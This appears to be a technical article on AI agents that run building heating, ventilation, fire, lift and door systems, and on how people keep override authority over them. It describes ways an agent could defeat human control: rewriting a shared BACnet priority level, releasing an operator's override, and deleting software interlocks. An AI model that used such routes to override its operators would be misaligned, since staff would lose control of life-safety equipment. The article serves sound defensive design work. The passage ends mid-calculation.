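# Human override and failure modes when AI agents control physical building systems

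## How buildings are controlled and what AI agents are given to do

Sensors, small controllers and supervisory software run the heating, cooling, ventilation, doors and alarms of a large building with little help from people. Engineers class these control systems as operational technology (OT), the term for computer systems that sense or drive physical equipment. In recent years developers have begun to add AI agents on top of these systems. The agents are programs that read a building's data and then either recommend commands to its operators or issue the commands themselves. How an agent fails, and whether a person can take back control in time, depends a good deal on where it sits in the control system and how much authority it has.

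### From one room to the whole building

On a cold morning, a wall sensor in an office measures 19°C and sends the reading to a local controller, often a small box above the ceiling. The controller compares the reading with its setpoint, or target value, of 21°C and opens a valve that lets hot water into a heating coil. As the room warms, it closes the valve. The sensor, controller and valve together form a control loop. The US standards agency NIST's *Guide to Operational Technology (OT) Security* (2023) gives an example that uses air instead of water. When the temperature or humidity strays outside its setpoints, the controller signals a variable air volume box, a unit in the duct that meters air into the room, to pass more or less air.

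Loops also depend on one another. The coil can heat the room only if the water reaching it is hot, and a separate loop at the boiler controls the water temperature. NIST notes that one loop's setpoint may depend on a value that another loop determines, and that loops repeat at intervals ranging from milliseconds to minutes. A change to one loop therefore affects the loops that depend on it. If someone lowers the boiler's water temperature by ten degrees to save gas, then on a cold enough day every room valve in the building will be fully open and every room will still be cold, even though no loop has malfunctioned.

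The building management system (BMS) sits above the local controllers and consists of the software and controllers that monitor and command heating, cooling, ventilation and related equipment. Many engineers, including NIST's, call it a building automation system. Staff use its screens to set schedules (for example, 21°C from 7 a.m. and 16°C overnight), change setpoints, and read histories and alarms.

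The US Department of Defense (DoD) numbers these layers in *UFC 4-010-06* (2023), its cybersecurity criteria for the control systems in its facilities. Simple wired sensors and actuators (the devices that move valves and dampers) are at Level 0, networked controllers at Levels 1 and 2, the junction between a building's own control network and the site-wide one at Level 3, servers and operator workstations at Level 4, and connections to outside networks at Level 5. Most of the control logic sits at Levels 1 and 2, and DoD wants designers to keep it working from local measurements and relying on the network as little as possible. A backup generator, for instance, should start when a local measurement shows that the mains supply has failed, and should never need a start command over the network. Similarly, if the link to the BMS drops at noon in a well-designed office, the room controller keeps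 holding 21°C. It may miss the evening setback, which wastes some heat but is harmless.

### Systems that stand apart

Fire alarms, smoke control, lift recall and exit-door release are life-safety systems, which protect people in an emergency. Sources differ on how far these systems belong to the BMS. NIST lists fire and door access among the things a building automation system may control. Two older US federal standards were much stricter. GSA's *Fire Alarm Systems*, from the agency that manages federal buildings, required fire alarms to be self-contained and able to work independently of every other building system, with an exception for mass notification. VA's *Fire Alarm Systems*, written for veterans' hospitals and clinics, explained that if a fire alarm shares equipment with the energy management or security system, downtime in that system also takes the fire alarm out of service.

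Designers who keep fire alarm and building automation systems separate still connect them at a few chosen points. Bushby (2001), in *Integrating Fire Alarm Systems with Building Automation and Control Systems*, described two kinds of connection. One is a gateway that lets other building systems read information from the fire alarm system while protecting it from interference. The other is a set of relays, switches that the fire alarm system operates directly to override the normal controls of fans, dampers and door locks. Relays suit simple ventilation, where fans are either on or off and dampers are fully open or shut. They suit variable-air-volume systems badly, because the fans change speed continuously and the dampers can be partly open. For those systems, Bushby argued, the fire alarm should command the ventilation system into a smoke-control mode and leave its own controllers to manage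 the equipment. The fans and dampers that an AI agent adjusts for comfort may therefore also have to move smoke during a fire.

Doors usually have their own system. A reader sends the badge's data to a door controller, and an access server, which may be in the building or in the cloud, approves or refuses entry. Lifts also have dedicated controllers. Their most important outside connection is to the fire alarm, which recalls the cars to a set floor.

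In a building wired this way, an agent with full command of the BMS could see a fire alarm but not silence it. This depends on the building's wiring, so the owner has to check it. Bushby favoured closer integration but warned that it would let many workstations send messages to fire alarm equipment.

### Two kinds of agent

A learned controller is one whose rule for choosing actions developers have trained on data, usually by reinforcement learning. In that method the program tries actions, often in a simulator first, and adjusts its rule to raise a numerical score. For a heating system the score at each time step might be

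$$r_t = -(E_t + \lambda D_t)$$

where *E* is the energy used, *D* is how far the rooms have strayed from a comfortable range, and λ sets how much discomfort counts against energy. Numbers go in (temperatures, weather, occupancy) and numbers come out (a water temperature, a fan speed). Anything the designers left out of the score, such as wear on a compressor that switches on and off too often, has no weight in training.

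A language-model agent uses a large language model to read building data, both text and numbers, and to issue advice or commands through software tools. If asked why the third floor is too warm, it might fetch the sensor history, look up the air handler's manual and propose a lower supply temperature. Neubauer, Hong and colleagues (2026) reviewed 66 studies of these models in heating, ventilation and air conditioning in *Large Language Models for HVAC Operations in Building Energy Systems*. They concluded that the models are useful mainly for connecting scattered information (cryptic sensor names, manuals, work orders) and much less useful as replacements for existing controllers.

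The two kinds of AI tend to run at different levels. *Principles for the Secure Integration of Artificial Intelligence in Operational Technology* (2025), by the US cybersecurity agency CISA and allied agencies, uses a layered model of industrial control much like DoD's. In that model, machine learning typically runs in the operational layers, from field devices up to site-wide supervision, and language models run in the business networks above. In buildings, a learned controller generally sends setpoints to the local controllers, which operate the valves.

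Language models stay at the higher levels of building control partly because they are slow. Neubauer and colleagues found that they take seconds to minutes per cycle, while ventilation loops need decisions within a second or a few seconds, so they judged direct closed-loop control infeasible. This is plainly right for fast loops such as duct pressure. It is less clear for a room's setpoint, which needs revising at most a few times an hour, and one system in their own review, Office-in-the-Loop, did issue setpoints in a real office.

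### How much authority an agent has

Suppose an agent calculates that the boiler water could run at 60°C instead of 70°C. If the agent is only allowed to advise, it displays the suggestion, and an operator enters the new value or ignores it. If it needs approval to act, it prepares the command and waits for someone to accept it, an arrangement called human in the loop. If it is allowed to act without approval, it sets the new value itself, and the staff find out from a log, an alarm or a complaint.

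Neubauer and colleagues use a similar scale but divide actions taken without approval into low-risk and high-risk groups. Comfort setpoints count as low risk, while equipment sequencing, emergency ventilation and emergency boiler shutdown count as high risk. They placed four of the 66 studies in the low-risk group and none in the high-risk group.

An owner can, and probably should, give an agent different levels of authority over different equipment. Operators come under time pressure once an agent can act without approval, because a problem can then grow before they know about it. Requiring approval has a different weakness, since an operator who accepts forty sensible suggestions a day may not read the next one closely.

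### Taking control back, and why "off" may not be safe

An *override* is a command from a person, or from a higher-ranking system, that replaces the automatic one. The University of Calgary's *Building Automation System* (2025) design standard requires that facilities staff be able to override a setpoint from the BMS screen. Whether the new value holds depends on how the controller ranks competing commands. DoD suggests that designers consider "hand-off-auto" switches, which let someone at the equipment run it manually.

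An *interlock* is a fixed mechanism that blocks or forces an action whenever a stated condition holds, regardless of the controller's commands. In Bushby's example, an interlock keeps a fan from running while the dampers are shut, because that could overstress the ducts. An *alarm* changes nothing in the plant until somebody responds. In one of NIST's examples, a sensor detects a high temperature in a server room, and control-centre staff then switch on an auxiliary air conditioner.

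A *fallback controller* is the conventional control that takes over when staff switch the AI off, when it loses its connection, or when its commands fall outside allowed limits. It can be as simple as the fixed heating schedule the building used before the AI. The *safe state* is the condition equipment should take when control fails, and it varies by equipment. DoD requires outside-air dampers in cold climates to fail closed, which keeps freezing air out. It advises designers to consider having zones where most of the heat comes from inside fail to full cooling. One building may contain both, so no single "off" command could put all of its equipment into a safe state.

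People may have little time to intervene when cooling fails in a data hall. Servers turn nearly all the electricity they draw into heat, and they continue to do so after the cooling stops. As a rough example, a hall with 100 kilowatts of servers might hold 500 cubic metres of air, which weighs about 600 kilograms. Warming that air by 1°C takes about 600 kilojoules, which the servers give off in six seconds. If the air alone absorbed the heat, the hall would warm by 10°C a minute. The racks, floor and walls absorb much of the heat, so the real rise is slower, but an engineer who has to drive to the site may well arrive too late.

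Fans and pumps maintain more than temperature. In a hospital isolation room for airborne infections, fans extract more air than the supply brings in, so air leaks inward from the corridor and the infection stays inside. If the fans stop, the pressure difference disappears and the room no longer contains the infection, even though it looks the same.

Stopping an agent only prevents it from sending more commands. A local controller may well keep holding the last setpoint it received, however bad, until a person, a timer or a fallback controller replaces it. For the building to be safe, something else must supply sound commands, and the equipment must reach the right state for its purpose.

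DoD's criteria prohibit designers from relying on an operator to start a backup unit, because the operator is too likely to be absent or do the wrong thing. For a data centre, they suggest a standalone cooling unit that starts from its own thermostat. They also recommend that a critical room needing 65°F (about 18°C) all year round have no setpoint or schedule that anyone can change over the network. This prevents an AI agent from setting the wrong value, but it also prevents staff from correcting the value remotely.

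### What different kinds of evidence can show

Engineering standards set out what designers are supposed to build, and they are good evidence of which failures engineers take seriously. But they don't reliably show what is in the plant room. NIST estimates that equipment there often stays in service for 10 to 15 years or longer, and a manual switch shown on the drawings may have seized.

Studies of alarms and supervision measure how people behave when a machine does most of the work. Many were done in hospitals, cockpits and industrial control rooms, so applying their findings to one engineer who looks after several office blocks requires inference.

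Field trials test learned controllers with real weather and real occupants, but they provide weak evidence about rare faults. If a controller runs for 90 days without a serious fault, and the days are independent, the true fault rate could still be as high as about one day in thirty, at 95% confidence. A research team watching a trial closely may also catch problems that an ordinary facilities office would miss.

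Few language-model agents have been tested in physical buildings. Of the 15 control studies that Neubauer and colleagues reviewed, 12 took place only in simulation, and across all 66 studies they counted four pilots and no sustained operational deployment. Repeated runs of the same system can also give different answers, so a score from a single run probably overstates its performance. The models most often tested were GPT-4 and GPT-4o, which are now several generations old. Newer models may well reason better about a building, but that alone does not fix a missing interlock.

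Accident and outage reports show that a particular chain of failures can happen, and the best ones record minute by minute what people tried. They cannot show how often such failures occur, because nobody counts the times an operator quietly fixed the problem. Reports involving conventional automation apply to AI only by analogy. Records of break-ins show what any software with the same access to a building's network could reach, though an AI agent might never take the intruder's path by mistake. Official guidance records what agencies expect of building owners. It is based more on engineering judgement than on trials, and it does not measure how well the recommended safeguards work.

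## How an operator's command overrides an automatic one

A supply fan may receive conflicting commands from a time schedule, an AI agent, an operator at a BMS screen and a fire alarm system. Many buildings resolve such conflicts through BACnet, a communication protocol that lets controllers and software from different makers work together. *Changing the BACnet Present Value*, a guide from Chipkin, a firm that sells BACnet software, points out that any device on a BACnet network can write to the writable values of any other. The protocol therefore needs a rule for choosing among competing commands.

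### The priority array

A BACnet controller keeps a *priority array* for each output it commands, a list of sixteen slots ranked from level 1 (highest) to level 16 (lowest). Each slot holds either a value or a Null, which means there is no command at that level. The controller continuously searches the list from level 1 down and obeys the first value it finds. ASHRAE (2025), the engineering society that publishes the BACnet standard, set this out in a ruling on the standard's wording. To release a command ("relinquish" it, in BACnet's vocabulary), the sender writes a Null into the same slot. A command sent without a level goes into slot 16. If all sixteen slots are Null, the controller uses a preset value called the relinquish default.

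Beckhoff's *Command prioritization*, a manual page from a controller maker, lists standard names for five of the levels. Level 1 is for manual life safety, level 2 for automatic life safety, level 5 for critical equipment control (defrosting, for example), level 6 for minimum on and off times, and level 8 for the manual operator. Each site can assign the other eleven. The names are only suggestions, according to Chipkin, and the array does not check whether a command at level 8 came from a person.

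### A worked example

Suppose a fan's speed ranges from 0 to 100% and its relinquish default is 0%. The schedule writes at level 16, the agent at level 10, the operator at level 8 and the fire system at level 2. In this building the fire system stops the fan, though in another it might run the fan to move smoke.

| Time | Event | Level 2 (fire) | Level 8 (operator) | Level 10 (agent) | Level 16 (schedule) | Fan speed |
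|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 07:00 | Schedule writes 70% | – | – | – | 70 | 70% |
| 09:00 | Agent writes 50% | – | – | 50 | 70 | 50% |
| 10:00 | Operator writes 90% | – | 90 | 50 | 70 | 90% |
| 10:30 | Agent writes 40% | – | 90 | 40 | 70 | 90% |
| 11:00 | Fire system writes 0% | 0 | 90 | 40 | 70 | 0% |
| 11:20 | Fire system releases | – | 90 | 40 | 70 | 90% |
| 12:00 | Operator releases | – | – | 40 | 70 | 40% |
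| 13:00 | Agent releases | – | – | – | 70 | 70% |
| 18:00 | Schedule releases | – | – | – | – | 0% |

The operator's 90% command takes priority over the agent's command but does not erase it, and the controller keeps storing whatever the agent writes. The fan therefore drops to 40% at noon. It has not run at that speed all day, and the operator may never have seen that value on the screen. The restart at 11:20 could also surprise someone, because the fan returns to 90% as soon as the fire system releases it.

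If the agent's server crashes at 12:30, before the agent releases its command, nothing writes a Null, and the 40% stays in slot 10 and outranks the schedule until somebody notices. Granderson, Velmurugan and colleagues (2026) address this problem in *Cultivating the Next Generation of Analytics Software*. Their team at Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory worked with companies whose analytics software writes corrections into existing BMSs, in 44 buildings so far. They recommend that such software send a "heartbeat" signal each time it exchanges data with the BMS, most commonly every five minutes, and that the BMS return to its own control sequences when the signal stops. For the fan, those sequences would have to clear slot 10 or write at a higher priority.

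Equipment protection can also delay an operator's command. If the controller enforces a minimum running time at level 6 and an operator sends a level 8 command to stop a newly started fan, the fan will keep running until that time is up.

### An agent at the operator's level

Suppose the agent also writes at level 8 and repeats its command every five minutes. At 10:00 the operator writes 90% at level 8, replacing the agent's 50%. At 10:05 the agent writes 50% again, and the fan slows down. The array keeps only the latest value written at each level, so the operator's command no longer exists anywhere in the controller. The operator may well have left the room after seeing 90% accepted on the screen.

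Releasing a command can also cause trouble, because either party can empty the shared slot. If the operator overrides the agent just before the agent shuts down and writes a Null to release its own command, that Null deletes the operator's command and the fan returns to its schedule.

Default settings make this mistake easy. VOLTTRON's *BACnet Driver*, part of the documentation for an open-source platform that runs software agents in buildings, gives level 8 as the highest level agents may use unless the installer sets a stricter limit. An agent whose installer names no level writes at 16, and the sample configuration stops agents at 10. OPC Foundation's *B.5 Write with priority*, a specification for linking BACnet to another industrial protocol, makes level 8 the default for anything written through the link. Schneider Electric uses the same default for programs on its Andover Continuum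 workstations. Level 8 is a sensible default when a person types the value, but an agent that uses the same connection gets the same priority as that person.

The same conflict occurs with ordinary automation. Schneider Electric's support note *Forcing a value from the BACnet front-end will be overridden* (2018) describes an operator forcing a value from the BMS screen, which is then replaced by a controller script that runs once a second. The note does not give the priority level. The remedy was to rewrite the script so that it checks for an override first, which an operator could hardly do during a problem.

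An operator whose commands an agent keeps overriding may try a higher priority level. On one Siemens system, the operator's "Manual" action writes to level 8 and the "Emergency" action writes to level 1. An Emergency command would override the agent, but it would also override automatic fire commands at level 2 for as long as it stayed in place, so it is a poor way to correct a fan speed.

It is better to give the agent its own priority level, ranked below every level that people use, and level 10 may still rank too high. *Lighting Control*, a manual for a building management platform, puts permanent overrides at level 8 but temporary ones at level 13, so an agent at level 10 would take precedence over every temporary override in that building. But an agent at level 16 may have no effect. Beckhoff's *Priority controller* puts the controller's own program at level 15, where it would override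 the agent.

Old hardware can limit which priority levels the software can use. Granderson and colleagues found one controller that would not accept the software's commands. They suspect someone had disabled writes at lower priorities to protect a memory chip that can be rewritten only a limited number of times. An installer with such a controller might be tempted to use level 8.

### Setpoints that have no priority array

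Learned controllers usually write setpoints, which may not have a priority array. Chipkin explains that BACnet outputs always have one, but for stored values, which often include setpoints, the manufacturer decides. Without one, the device ignores priority levels and keeps the last value it received. If an operator changes a room's setpoint from 19°C to 21°C, the change lasts only until the learned controller next writes to it, even if the operator's command had a higher priority.

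Releasing such a setpoint is also misleading. Under the rule that ASHRAE quoted, a controller that receives a Null for one of these values leaves the value unchanged and reports that the write succeeded. ASHRAE adopted the rule to spare software needless errors, but it means that an agent can "release" a setpoint on shutdown and receive a confirmation while its last value stays in force. Before relying on an override, the owner should check what happens at each point the agent can write to when both the agent and a person command it.

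### Switches outside the network

People can also override equipment without sending a message, by using a hand-off-auto switch, which is usually near the motor it controls. The motor runs in "hand", stops in "off", and follows the controller only in "auto". The switch acts on the wiring between the controller and the motor, so no command can override it, whatever its priority level. This makes it a dependable way to take control of equipment away from an agent, if someone can reach the switch.

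Local panels vary more in how they override other commands. Beckhoff's scheme places commands from the control cabinet at level 7, just above those from the operator's screen, so someone at the cabinet can override the screen. A chiller described in *4.3 Priority assignment*, a page on the equipment manual site ManualsLib, lets staff choose where its commands come from. If they choose "Local" or "Remote" instead of "Network", the chiller ignores BACnet commands at every level.

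When a local mechanism has taken over an output, the agent's data can be wrong. BACnet has a status flag for this case, OVERRIDDEN. ManualsLib's *6.72 Status_Flags* defines it to mean that the output's reported value no longer represents the physical output. But the controller can raise the flag only if it can detect the local override, and a simple switch at the motor may not be wired to the controller.

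Suppose a technician turns the fan's switch to "off" and forgets it. The agent commands a speed of 40% and reads back 40%. The rooms grow stuffy, so it commands 60%, then 100%, and each time the reading matches the command while the fan stands still. When someone turns the switch back to "auto", the fan starts at full speed. Software can cause a similar jump. Control Solutions' *Binary Output Objects* describes a gateway on which a point marked "out of service" stores incoming commands and applies the highest-priority one when it returns to service.

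An airflow sensor or a motor current measurement would reveal the fault within minutes, but an agent that checks only its own commands cannot detect it.

### How often people override, and how often they forget

People who maintain building controls describe overrides as routine, but their evidence is mostly testimony, and none of the accounts cited here gives a rate. Calabrese (2014), in *Operator Error*, a column by a controls engineer, reported that people in the trade often find systems at least partly overridden, with equipment switched off or forced on regardless of the design. Lin, Pritoni and colleagues (2020), in *Can We Fix It Automatically?*, listed ten common problems that software might correct, including the forgotten override, which an operator meant to be short but unintentionally left in place. One of the three software providers they worked with chose to work on this problem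 because widespread, improper overriding was very common among its clients.

Larger surveys count faults in a way that hides overrides. *Empirical Analysis of the Prevalence of HVAC Faults in Commercial Buildings* (Crowe, Chen and colleagues, 2023) covers fault reports on more than 60,000 pieces of equipment. On any given day, 40% of air handlers had a reported fault of some kind, and over the whole study 35% had at least one involving the cooling-coil valve. The team grouped faults by the component or measurement affected, so a stuck valve can look the same as one that someone forced open and forgot.

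Occupants also override automatic control. *The After-Hours HVAC Blind Spot*, an article in the trade magazine *Buildings*, describes offices where tenants have the manufacturer's wall controllers. Unless the BMS locks or limits those controllers, a tenant who restarts one unit in the evening can keep it running until the next scheduled event, along with shared outdoor equipment and sometimes the ventilation. Other occupants block a vent or trick a thermostat, which doesn't appear in any priority array.

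Granderson and colleagues describe an override that reduced comfort. Shortly after 2 p.m. on an August day, it held a chilled-water valve partly open. The supply air had been too warm even with the valve fully open, so the override made the cooling worse. It stayed in place until about 9 the next morning, when software diagnosed it and an operator authorised its release. The valve then reopened fully and the air cooled.

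The energy wasted by overrides is harder to estimate. utiliVisor's *The Impact of Manual Overrides on Efficiency* describes a power cut that cleared a site's forgotten overrides. Adjusted for weather, chiller load was then 6% lower and consumption was 8% to 25% lower, depending on the building. The company sells energy services and had helped to optimise the same plant a few years earlier. An outage also resets things other than overrides, and there was no comparison site, so the figures show that the waste can be large but not that large waste is typical.

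In a simple duct system, a fan's power rises with roughly the cube of its speed. If the operator in the worked example forgets to release the 90% command and the schedule would have set the fan to 70%, the fan draws about (90/70)³, or 2.1, times the power it needs. It also runs all night, because the schedule's evening command has lower priority than the operator's.

Newer versions of BACnet make old overrides easier to trace. Besides the priority array, a controller can keep a matching list of who issued each command (ASHRAE, 2024) and another of when each arrived. The second list is useful because the single "last command" time resets when someone releases a higher-priority command, even if the command now in force is months old (ASHRAE, 2020). Some BMSs gather override details on one screen, such as the page described in Trane's *All Points in Override*, which lists every overridden point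 with its level, its value and the time of the latest override.

### Timed and permanent overrides

The obvious way to deal with forgotten overrides is to make them expire. Fowler (2014), writing for an energy consultancy, suggested an easily reached physical button that overrides the automatic control in software for a set time, such as 24 hours. Fowler also wanted alerts for equipment not in automatic mode, and warned against blocking overrides entirely.

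Products differ in how strictly they limit the duration of an operator's override. The system in *Setting timed overrides* requires the operator to choose a duration. Trane's *Override Object* describes an optional tick-box for expiry, and Johnson Controls' *What is a command?* describes an override that expires "Never", with an optional note. Schneider Electric's I/A Series G3 system lets the owner set a maximum duration for the whole site, which removes the permanent option.

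That option is worth keeping because a repair may take longer than expected, and an override that expires overnight could start a pump while part of its pipework is missing. Electricians use physical locks and tags for this reason. CIM's *HVAC Switchboards*, a guide to finding switches left in the wrong position, tells readers not to touch any switchboard that carries such a tag. A software override, timed or permanent, should never be the only protection for someone working on a machine. A power cut can clear even a permanent override, because the controllers Chipkin describes restart with every slot empty.

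If an operator overrides an AI agent because it is behaving badly, the same agent regains control when the override expires, possibly with nobody watching. The operator therefore needs a way to lock out the agent as well as override its latest command. VOLTTRON's *Global Override Specification* describes such a lock. A building administrator can block agents from writing to one device or a whole building, for a set time or indefinitely, and the lock stays in place if the platform restarts. The administrator can also choose to return the equipment to its default values immediately. Otherwise, the agent's last commands stay in force after the lock is on.

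Overrides for everyday comfort changes should probably expire after a few hours to a day, with an easy way to extend them. Overrides for repairs, or against an agent that staff no longer trust, should last until a named person ends them, with regular reminders. Granderson and colleagues recommend a similar approach, in which software checks the priority array for overrides that have outlasted a threshold and maintenance staff keep the final authority to release them. Lin and colleagues also required the operator's approval before their software cleared an override. That approval matters more when the software is the agent that the operator overrode, because an agent allowed to release "unnecessary" overrides by itself could undo a person's attempt to take control.

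### What unrecorded overrides do to training data

Some learned controllers keep learning after installation. At each step they record the building's state, the action they took and the state that followed, and they use these records to improve their estimate of what each action does. When an override is hidden from the controller, the controller records the action it commanded instead of the one the equipment carried out.

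Take a controller that models a room's temperature over each quarter of an hour as

$$T_{t+1} = T_t + h - b\,u_t$$

where *h* is the warming from sun, people and equipment, *u* is how far the cooling valve is open (from 0 to 1), and *b* is the cooling that a fully open valve provides. Say that *h* is 0.5°C and *b* is really 1.0°C. The controller opens the valve fully and expects the room to cool by 0.5°C. But a technician has fixed the valve at 20%, so the room warms by 0.3°C. If the controller records *u* = 1, the only value of *b* that fits is 0.2, a fifth of the truth. Real algorithms blend new data with old, so the estimate would drift towards 0.2 instead of jumping there. Once the technician frees the valve, the controller will tend to open it too far and overcool the room.

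Mulayim, Pergantis and colleagues (2025) described this kind of data corruption in *Comparative Field Deployment of Model-Based Reinforcement Learning and Model Predictive Control*, after running a learned controller for a month in an occupied house in Indiana. They were concerned about communication faults, which can stop a command from reaching the thermostat, not human overrides. A controller with a fixed model loses only a little control when a command goes missing, but one that learns online may learn from a command that was never carried out, and its behaviour can become unstable. They advise reading the setpoint back from the thermostat before using the data, and discarding any record in which the chosen and actual actions differ.

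Reading a value back catches only some overrides. If an operator outranks the agent in the priority array, the agent reads back the operator's value and the mismatch is plain. But if someone has turned a hand-off-auto switch, the agent reads back its own value, so the check doesn't reveal that its record is false. Even a setpoint the thermostat has accepted can mislead. In the Indiana house, the thermostat relied on its own, coarser sensor and often stopped the heating earlier than the controller had predicted, which biased the training data without any override or lost message. Measurements of what the equipment is doing, such as airflow, valve position or power, are safer evidence.

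People probably override most on the hottest and coldest days, so a controller trained without the hours affected by overrides would have the least data on the weather in which mistakes matter most. Its training data would also not show that anyone had objected to its actions. A better log would record each override as a separate event, with the value the person chose, the value the agent would have set and, if the operator will type it, the reason.

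## Safety interlocks for fire, smoke, lifts and doors

An operator's override helps only if someone notices a problem and has time to act. Smoke can fill a corridor within minutes, so building codes require interlocks that respond to a detector without waiting for a person. In a building that follows those codes, a smoke detector's signal overrides the last command from an AI agent, an operator or a time schedule. In the United States, states and cities turn model codes into law, often with changes. Other countries' codes differ in the details.

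### What a smoke signal sets off

Suppose a smoke detector on the third floor of an office tower signals the fire panel, which controls the fire alarm system. Dust or burnt toast can set off a single detector, so the panel may wait for a second one before it takes the more disruptive steps. *Fire Alarm Sequence of Events*, a checklist from the City of Little Rock, Arkansas, allows this delay. When someone pulls an alarm handle or water flows in the sprinkler pipes, the checklist calls for the alarm to sound on all floors, smoke doors and smoke dampers to shut, air handlers to stop, locked exit doors to unlatch, lifts to return, and fans to start pressurising the stairs to keep smoke out. The list for smoke detectors begins the same way.

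The US fire alarm code, NFPA 72, calls such steps emergency control functions. *Safety many systems one control*, an article in the trade magazine Electrical Contractor, quotes the code's explanation that these are "observed functions, not equipment or devices". When a fan has to shut down, the function is the shutdown, so an inspector should watch the fan stop, because a panel can send the right command to a motor that never receives it.

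Whether the fans stop depends on the building. The International Mechanical Code requires smoke detectors in return-air systems that move more than 2,000 cubic feet (about 57 cubic metres) a minute. A detector that senses smoke must shut the system down, since a running fan would carry smoke from the third floor to the others. Ventilation that forms part of a smoke-control system must instead switch to its smoke-control mode. In a typical design, the extract fan then pulls smoke out of the third floor while supply fans push air into the floors above and below, and some dampers must open while others close to match. If a programmer or an AI agent set every fan in that building to stop when smoke was detected, it would disable the smoke control.

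Three codes cover the recall of lifts in a fire. Facilitiesnet's *NFPA 72* explains that the building or life safety code requires recall, chapter 21 of NFPA 72 covers the connection to the fire alarm, and section 2.27 of the lift code, ASME A17.1, covers the lift itself. Detectors in the lift lobbies, shaft and machine room normally trigger the recall, although local officials can ask for more triggers, as those in Little Rock do. The cars travel without stopping to a set floor, usually the one with the main exit, and open their doors. If the smoke is on that floor, they go to another. They then stop responding to passengers' calls until a firefighter takes control with a key. This takeover failed at Grenfell Tower in London in 2017.

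Firefighters may also need to change how the fans are running, because smoke can drift and the automatic sequence may have responded to the wrong floor. Section 909.16 of the International Building Code (IBC) requires a firefighters' panel in buildings with mechanical smoke control. Its switches override every other control point in the building, manual or automatic. They also override devices that protect equipment, such as the cut-out that stops a fan before freezing air bursts a heating coil, so firefighters can keep a staircase clear of smoke even if a coil bursts. On a BACnet system, these commands belong at priority level 1, above the fire alarm's automatic commands.

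### Locks that open and locks that stay shut

A *fail-safe* lock unlocks when it loses power. A common example is the electromagnetic lock, in which a magnet on the frame holds a steel plate on the door while current flows. A *fail-secure* lock stays locked when it loses power, but on most doors with such a lock the inside handle still works mechanically. If a server room has this kind of door, people inside can leave during a power cut, but anyone outside needs a key to enter.

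Electromagnetic locks are riskier for escape because they keep the door locked from both sides. The codes therefore require several ways to release them. iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Electromagnetic Locks* (2022) reproduces the rule for one common arrangement. A sensor on the inside must unlock the door when it detects a person approaching, and the door must also unlock if either the sensor or the lock loses power. The manufacturer SDC Security (2022) also describes a required button, marked "Push to Exit", that releases the lock for 30 seconds independently of the access-control electronics. The lock must also open on a signal from the fire alarm or sprinklers, if the building has them.

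A door whose lock has a backup battery may well stay locked through a mains failure and open hours later, when the battery runs down. Electrical Contractor's *Miscellaneous fire focus interfacing fire alarm systems* explained that the 2010 edition of NFPA 72 exempted locks with their own dedicated power supply from one of the general release rules, provided they opened when that supply failed.

Security and escape conflict most at these doors. A false alarm at night can release every electromagnetic lock in a building, including the one on the pharmacy store. In most buildings, the codes give escape priority. Designers can avoid much of the conflict by fitting fail-secure locks with mechanical inside handles, which let people leave without letting anyone in. This works for the pharmacy store, but not where the lock is meant to keep people inside.

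### A locked ward

Patients in hospital dementia and psychiatric units could come to serious harm if they wandered out alone. US codes therefore permit *controlled egress* in these units, meaning doors that stay locked against people leaving. iDigHardware's *Decoded fire protection system requirements for special locking arrangements* (2026) sets out the conditions in the 2024 codes. The building needs sprinklers or smoke detection, and the doors must unlock when either of these activates or when the lock loses power. States such as South Carolina (2024) have written the same rule into law. During a fire in a dementia unit, confused patients may be able to walk into a stairwell, but the codes allow that risk because the alternative is to trap them.

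According to Locksmith Ledger's *Model Code Comparison*, both main families of US codes let designers omit some of the automatic door releases in behavioural-health units, and in maternity areas with systems that guard against child abduction. The reason, according to Locksmith Ledger's *Controlled Egress 101*, is that clinical staff stay with the patients and carry the key or credential that opens the door. Prison doors must unlock manually and also by at least one of the sprinklers, a manual fire alarm box or a signal from a constantly staffed post, according to the code text reproduced in iDigHardware's *2021 IBC Controlled Egress Locks in Health Care* (2022).

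The same smoke signal should therefore open one door in this hospital and may leave another shut, even if the two have identical locks. The right response depends on the patients' clinical needs and on what the local official has approved, so an AI agent could not work it out from the hardware or the door's history.

Evacuating a psychiatric unit depends on having enough staff on duty, each with a working key. If the key is an electronic badge that the access server has to approve, a server fault could lock in the nurses along with the patients. A mechanical key avoids this, as does the remote switch described in Campus Safety's *The Lowdown on Codes for Electrified Locks in Healthcare Facilities*. Staff can operate the switch from the nurses' station or fire command centre, and it must break the power to the lock directly. The IBC doesn't require the switch in psychiatric units, but a hospital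 would probably be wise to fit one, or an equivalent that needs no software.

### Wires and software

Designers can build an interlock in wiring or in software. A diagram in NFPA's *A Guide to Fire Alarm Basics* shows a fire panel operating the lift, the fire door and the smoke control through three relays. Like a hand-off-auto switch, a relay that stops a fan acts on the motor's wiring, so no command can override it. A software interlock stops the fan with an instruction in a controller ("if smoke, set fan to 0%") or a high-priority network message.

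A wired interlock has few parts, needs no network, and cannot change during a software update. A technician can test it in a minute. But it is crude, as Bushby pointed out about relays and variable-speed fans, and bypassing it with a short wire during a repair leaves no record. A software interlock can hold a stairwell at a set pressure, coordinate dozens of dampers and log each action, but it depends on a working processor, a delivered message and the correct priority level. Any person or AI agent with permission to edit the controller's program can also delete it.

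The designer of a wired interlock can also choose what happens when the wire breaks. If the relay needs current to keep a door locked, a cut wire releases the door. NFPA 72 uses the term Class D for circuits that perform their safety action when they fail. The code used to require the fire panel's interface to be within three feet (0.9 metres) of the equipment it triggers. The 2025 edition extends this to 20 feet if the wires run in metal, and sets no limit for Class D circuits, according to Security Sales & Integration's *Fireside Chat*. Distance matters less for these circuits because damage to the wire produces the safe result.

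A hardwired interlock is probably better than software for stopping a fan or releasing a lock. Smoke control with variable speeds needs software, which should run in controllers that the agent has no permission to write to or reprogram.

### Keeping the agent and the interlock apart

An interlock protects against an agent's mistake only if the cause of the mistake doesn't also disable the interlock. Suppose a temperature sensor in a data hall has drifted and reads 22°C when the air is at 35°C. The agent responds to the false reading by slowing the fans. If the backup cooler relies on the same sensor, it stays off. A standalone cooler with its own thermostat, as DoD suggests, would start.

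The processor and the network need the same separation because, as VA said of fire alarms, both systems stop when shared equipment fails. On a shared network, an agent that requests thousands of readings a second may also delay a safety message. Healthcare Facilities Today's *Fire alarm systems can provide emergency control function of non-fire alarm systems* (2013) notes that connected systems must not interfere with the fire alarm. The agent may still need to receive a signal when an alarm is active, so that it stops issuing commands and doesn't learn from the hours when the fire system ran the fans, but that signal can be one-way.

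Shared causes quickly erode the benefit of a second protection. Take two protections that each fail once in a hundred times. If they fail independently, both fail together once in 10,000 times. But if a tenth of each one's failures come from a cause that disables both, such as a common power supply, the probability of losing both is about

$$0.1 \times 0.01 + (0.9 \times 0.01)^2 \approx 0.0011$$

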